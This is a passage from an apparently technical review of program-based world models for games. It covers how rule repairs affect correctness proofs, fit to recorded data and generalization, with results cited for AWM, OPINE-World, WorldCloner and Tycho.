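| Change to the game | Lines changed, usual structure | Lines changed, single function |
|---|---|---|
| Doors slide in a different direction | 5 | 314 |
| A new level adds objects and relations | 108 | 116 |
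| A timer counts down every third move instead of every second | 100 | 164 |

When one familiar mechanic changed, a well-organised program needed only a small correction. New kinds of object needed much larger corrections, and in that case the program's organisation made little difference.

### Whether a guarantee survives a repair

Part of a correctness proof can still hold after a rule is repaired, if the repair changes the rule's predictions in only some states. Suppose a learner has encountered a crate and changes "if a wall is ahead" to "if a wall or a crate is ahead". In any state with no crate ahead, the new rule makes the same prediction as the old one, so if the old rule was provably right there, the new one is too. Only the states with a crate ahead need a new proof, which must include a premise about what crates do.

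The same reasoning applies to a changed mechanic, but someone must also justify the premise that the rest of the world has stayed the same. A Lean-checked theorem stays valid after a repair if its proof never used the changed rule. Otherwise the system has to prove it again, as AWM did after correcting its two wrong rules.

A revised model may no longer fit past data unless the system checks that it does. AWM and OPINE-World test a revised model against all the data they have recorded. The published loop of Crespo-Fernández and colleagues checks only the current transition, so a revision could bring back a rule that an earlier transition had refuted.

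But keeping the whole record causes trouble when the world's rules change. If a yellow key opened a door yesterday but fails to open it today in the same state, no deterministic rule for that state can match both observations. The learner must either discard the old observation or add something to the state, such as the date or the level, that separates the two cases.

Changing a rule to fit a new observation corrects the prediction for that case but may make others wrong. Balloch and colleagues write that a single update of WorldCloner's rules brings "guaranteed improved next-state prediction". That can hold for the observed case, but it does not follow for other cases. WorldCloner widens a rule by extending the range of positions it covers. If the player has moved forward in columns 2 and 5, the widened rule also covers columns 3 and 4, where there may be a wall.

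Courtis and colleagues say that a program that matches the record is not guaranteed to be correct in states the agent has not visited. They had OPINE-World build programs for one game from a fixed record of 757 actions, then tested them on unseen transitions from random play. On average, the programs predicted 83.9% of these transitions exactly.

A model that fits the recorded data more closely does not always lead to better play. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) compared two ways of repairing a program that models a game. One repaired the program automatically after every failed check, and the other let the acting language model decide when to request a repair. Automatic repair produced programs that matched observed transitions much more accurately, but it scored 83.07 on the same 25 games, against 88.49 for the other method. Each figure comes from a single run. In a repeat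 with newer models, every method averaged at least 98.68, and automatic repair reduced the number of actions that the Claude models needed.
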